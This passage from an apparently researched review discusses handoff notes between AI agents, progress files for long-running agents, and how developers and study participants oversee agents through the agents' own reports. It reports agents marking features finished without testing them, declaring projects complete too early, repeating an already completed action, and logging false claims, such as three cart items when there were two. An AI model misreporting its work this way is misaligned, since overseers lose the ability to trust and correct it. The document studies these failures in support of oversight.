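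| Receiving model | F1 for lines: recent history | F1 for lines: structured state | All requirements met: recent history | All requirements met: structured state | All requirements met: full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.075 | 0.229 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.121 | 0.263 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.033 | 0.189 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.089 | 0.250 | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
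| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.147 | 0.261 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.031 | 0.192 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

Structured state helped every model find evidence, although the scores stayed low. The gain was largest in the 217 tasks where the predecessor had seen a relevant file early on and the recent history no longer mentioned it. Across all the tasks in which the predecessor had come across a relevant file, structured state kept 93.0% of those files' names, compared with 12.6% for the recent history. This advantage is almost built in, since the recent history covers only the end of the work. The comparison is still a useful warning about systems that pass on only the last few messages.

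The receiving models' success at finding the right files came mostly from the note. A simple program that copied file names out of the structured state found the files about as well as the models did (F1 of 0.578, compared with 0.531 to 0.599). The models were much better than the program at picking out the right lines.

On the continuation tasks, models met every requirement 7 to 12 percentage points more often with structured state. That result depends on how Li and colleagues scored the order tasks. When they added a check that the model had reported the right order status, the advantage fell slightly for GPT-5.4, to 6 points, but became a disadvantage of 4 to 10 points for the other five models. Most of those disadvantages could be due to chance, but the stricter score does not support the claim that structured state helped these five models complete a handoff without error.

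Li and colleagues also tested an ordinary prose summary with GPT-5.4. It met every requirement in 42.8% of tasks, compared with 52.1% for structured state and 44.7% for the recent history. This seems to contradict KC and Budathoki, who found little difference between structured notes and summaries. Part of the gap came from the set-up. Li and colleagues cut some summaries short to match the length of the structured state, and for the progress reports they told the model writing the structured state which fields the final report would need. Structured state had a smaller lead of 3 points in average score in the 429 tasks with neither problem.

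The type of task may explain more of the difference. In many of Li's tasks, the receiving model had to report the state of the work in set fields, and an account already organised by fields is close to the required answer. Li's models did not edit files or run tests, even in the coding tasks. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the successor had to repair a program.

Successors did not always use good information well. In one task, the predecessor had already changed the address on an order, and only the final report remained. Both accounts recorded the change. With structured state, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the order and sent the report, while Qwen 3.5 Plus changed the address again and finished without a report. Such repetition was rare. In the 19 tasks where both accounts clearly recorded a completed change, two of 114 runs with structured state repeated it and none with the recent history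 did. Repeating an address change is harmless, but repeating a payment or a dose of a drug would not be.

Even when Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the expected facts directly, it met every requirement in only 85.3% of tasks. The recipient therefore causes some of the failures that seem to come from the note.

### Progress files for long-running agents

An agent can also be its own successor. On a project that lasts for days, it works in a series of sessions, and each session starts without any memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts, where each new engineer arrives knowing nothing about the previous shift. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and files.)

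Anthropic's solution is a set of files that remain after a session ends. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, the first agent sets up a list of the features to build, a Git repository that stores each version of the code, and a progress file. In each later session, an agent adds to the project and leaves the code in a clean state. The feature list serves as a list of open items, and the progress file can hold what neither the list nor Git records, such as why an agent abandoned an approach.

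The design responds to failures described in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post. Some agents tried to do everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. Others marked features as finished without testing them from start to finish. Agents in later sessions sometimes saw earlier progress and wrongly declared the whole project complete. This last failure resembles the overstated success in developers' complaints, except that the agent misjudged inherited work instead of its own. A list of unfinished features lets the next agent check what remains before declaring the project complete.

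Anthropic's evidence comes from engineering experience. ZenML reports that the method, combined with browser testing tools, let Claude build production-quality web applications over many sessions. In a later post, Anthropic says that its work on harnesses and instructions raised Claude's performance well above the baseline before reaching a ceiling. Neither claim shows the effect of the progress file alone, so the improvement could have come from smaller steps, the browser tests or the list of features.

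This kind of advice can also go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its input limit, so engineers changed the harness to restart the model with a fresh input. According to the post, such fixes rest on assumptions about what a model can't do, which can stop being true when a better model arrives.

Practical guides give similar advice. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) recommends asking the agent for a completion report and then checking it, because users should trust evidence they can observe rather than the agent's closing statement. Soldani checked the book's claims about the product against Anthropic's documentation, which shows that the features exist but doesn't test whether people who follow the advice make fewer mistakes.

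KC and Budathoki's experiment is the closest test of a progress file's effect, and it suggests that such a file would save the next session some work. But their notes passed between agents only once, while a progress file may pass through dozens of sessions. Li and colleagues point out that errors could then spread. If one session wrongly records a feature as complete, later sessions may skip it, and the claim will look older and more settled with each handoff. They suggest following one task through several agents and comparing each completion record with what the agents actually did.

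### How developers read change summaries

Many work reports go to people, who can skim or skip them, unlike an agent reading its prompt. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. All of them used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily.

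Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They focused on checking the result, but there was so much code that they had to take shortcuts, such as "eyeballing" the agent's output, explanations and summary of changes for anything odd. One developer described reading the agent's reasoning and its closing summary of what it had changed and why, and concluding that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This check can reveal a mismatch between the agent's stated intentions and its visible work, but is much less likely to reveal something the agent neither did nor mentioned.

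Instead of reading the code, some developers also trusted that the agent had followed the plan they had agreed with it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although several said this depended on the quality of the tests. The OpenCode plugin passed its test and then hung, which shows the risk of relying on tests alone.

Developers also relied on the agent more when they knew less. One said they usually had to trust the agent when it used an unfamiliar library. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". This resembles the automation bias that may affect hurried physicians, but these developers knew they were deferring to the agent and explained why.

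Developers supervised the agent more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line because colleagues would need to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations.

Interviews can show that people skim summaries, but they can't measure how many errors people miss as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the developers gave agents fairly small tasks. Agents now take on longer jobs, which makes reading everything harder and skimming more tempting. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers who paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output.

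### Whether people catch errors in an agent's account

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people judge an agent's work from the agent's own account. The study used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and logs each step with a screenshot.

In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company gave an agent tasks such as comparing the price of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two.

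The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present the agent's work. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. One participant liked the checklist because, unlike the other two formats, it showed what the agent had failed to find. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

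In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an improved checklist, linked it to the full log and compared it with the log alone. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The checklist repeated the agent's own claims, so it showed a green tick if the agent falsely claimed in the log to have met a requirement.

| | Log alone | Log with checklist |
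|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Mean time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The checklist did not help people find more errors. The published figures imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display and accepted the other 11. The small gain in correct judgements came entirely from right answers. Participants had rejected two of these when they had only the log. People found errors faster with the checklist, but they were more confident when they missed one. The confidence interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero, and the study had only 12 participants, so the result needs repeating.

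A work report with neat headings and ticks could have the same effect on a developer. However, the experiment doesn't show how much damage a false tick does, because it varied only the display, and the agent's claims were equally false in both versions.

The closest clinical experiment is *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a randomised crossover study in which eight physicians answered questions about eight patients with heart failure, sometimes with the chart alone and sometimes with a model's summary as well. The study has a similar limit, because it tests whether having a summary changes physicians' answers but not what happens when the summary is wrong.

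A brief search found no experiment, clinical or in software, that varied the accuracy of a handoff note and measured the recipient's decisions. Such an experiment could borrow KC and Budathoki's design. Physicians would take over the same simulated patient with a note that lists the pending blood culture, leaves it out or gives the result as negative. The researchers would record who looked for the result and who changed the treatment. Comparing the second and third groups with the first would show how much harm the omission and the false statement each do.
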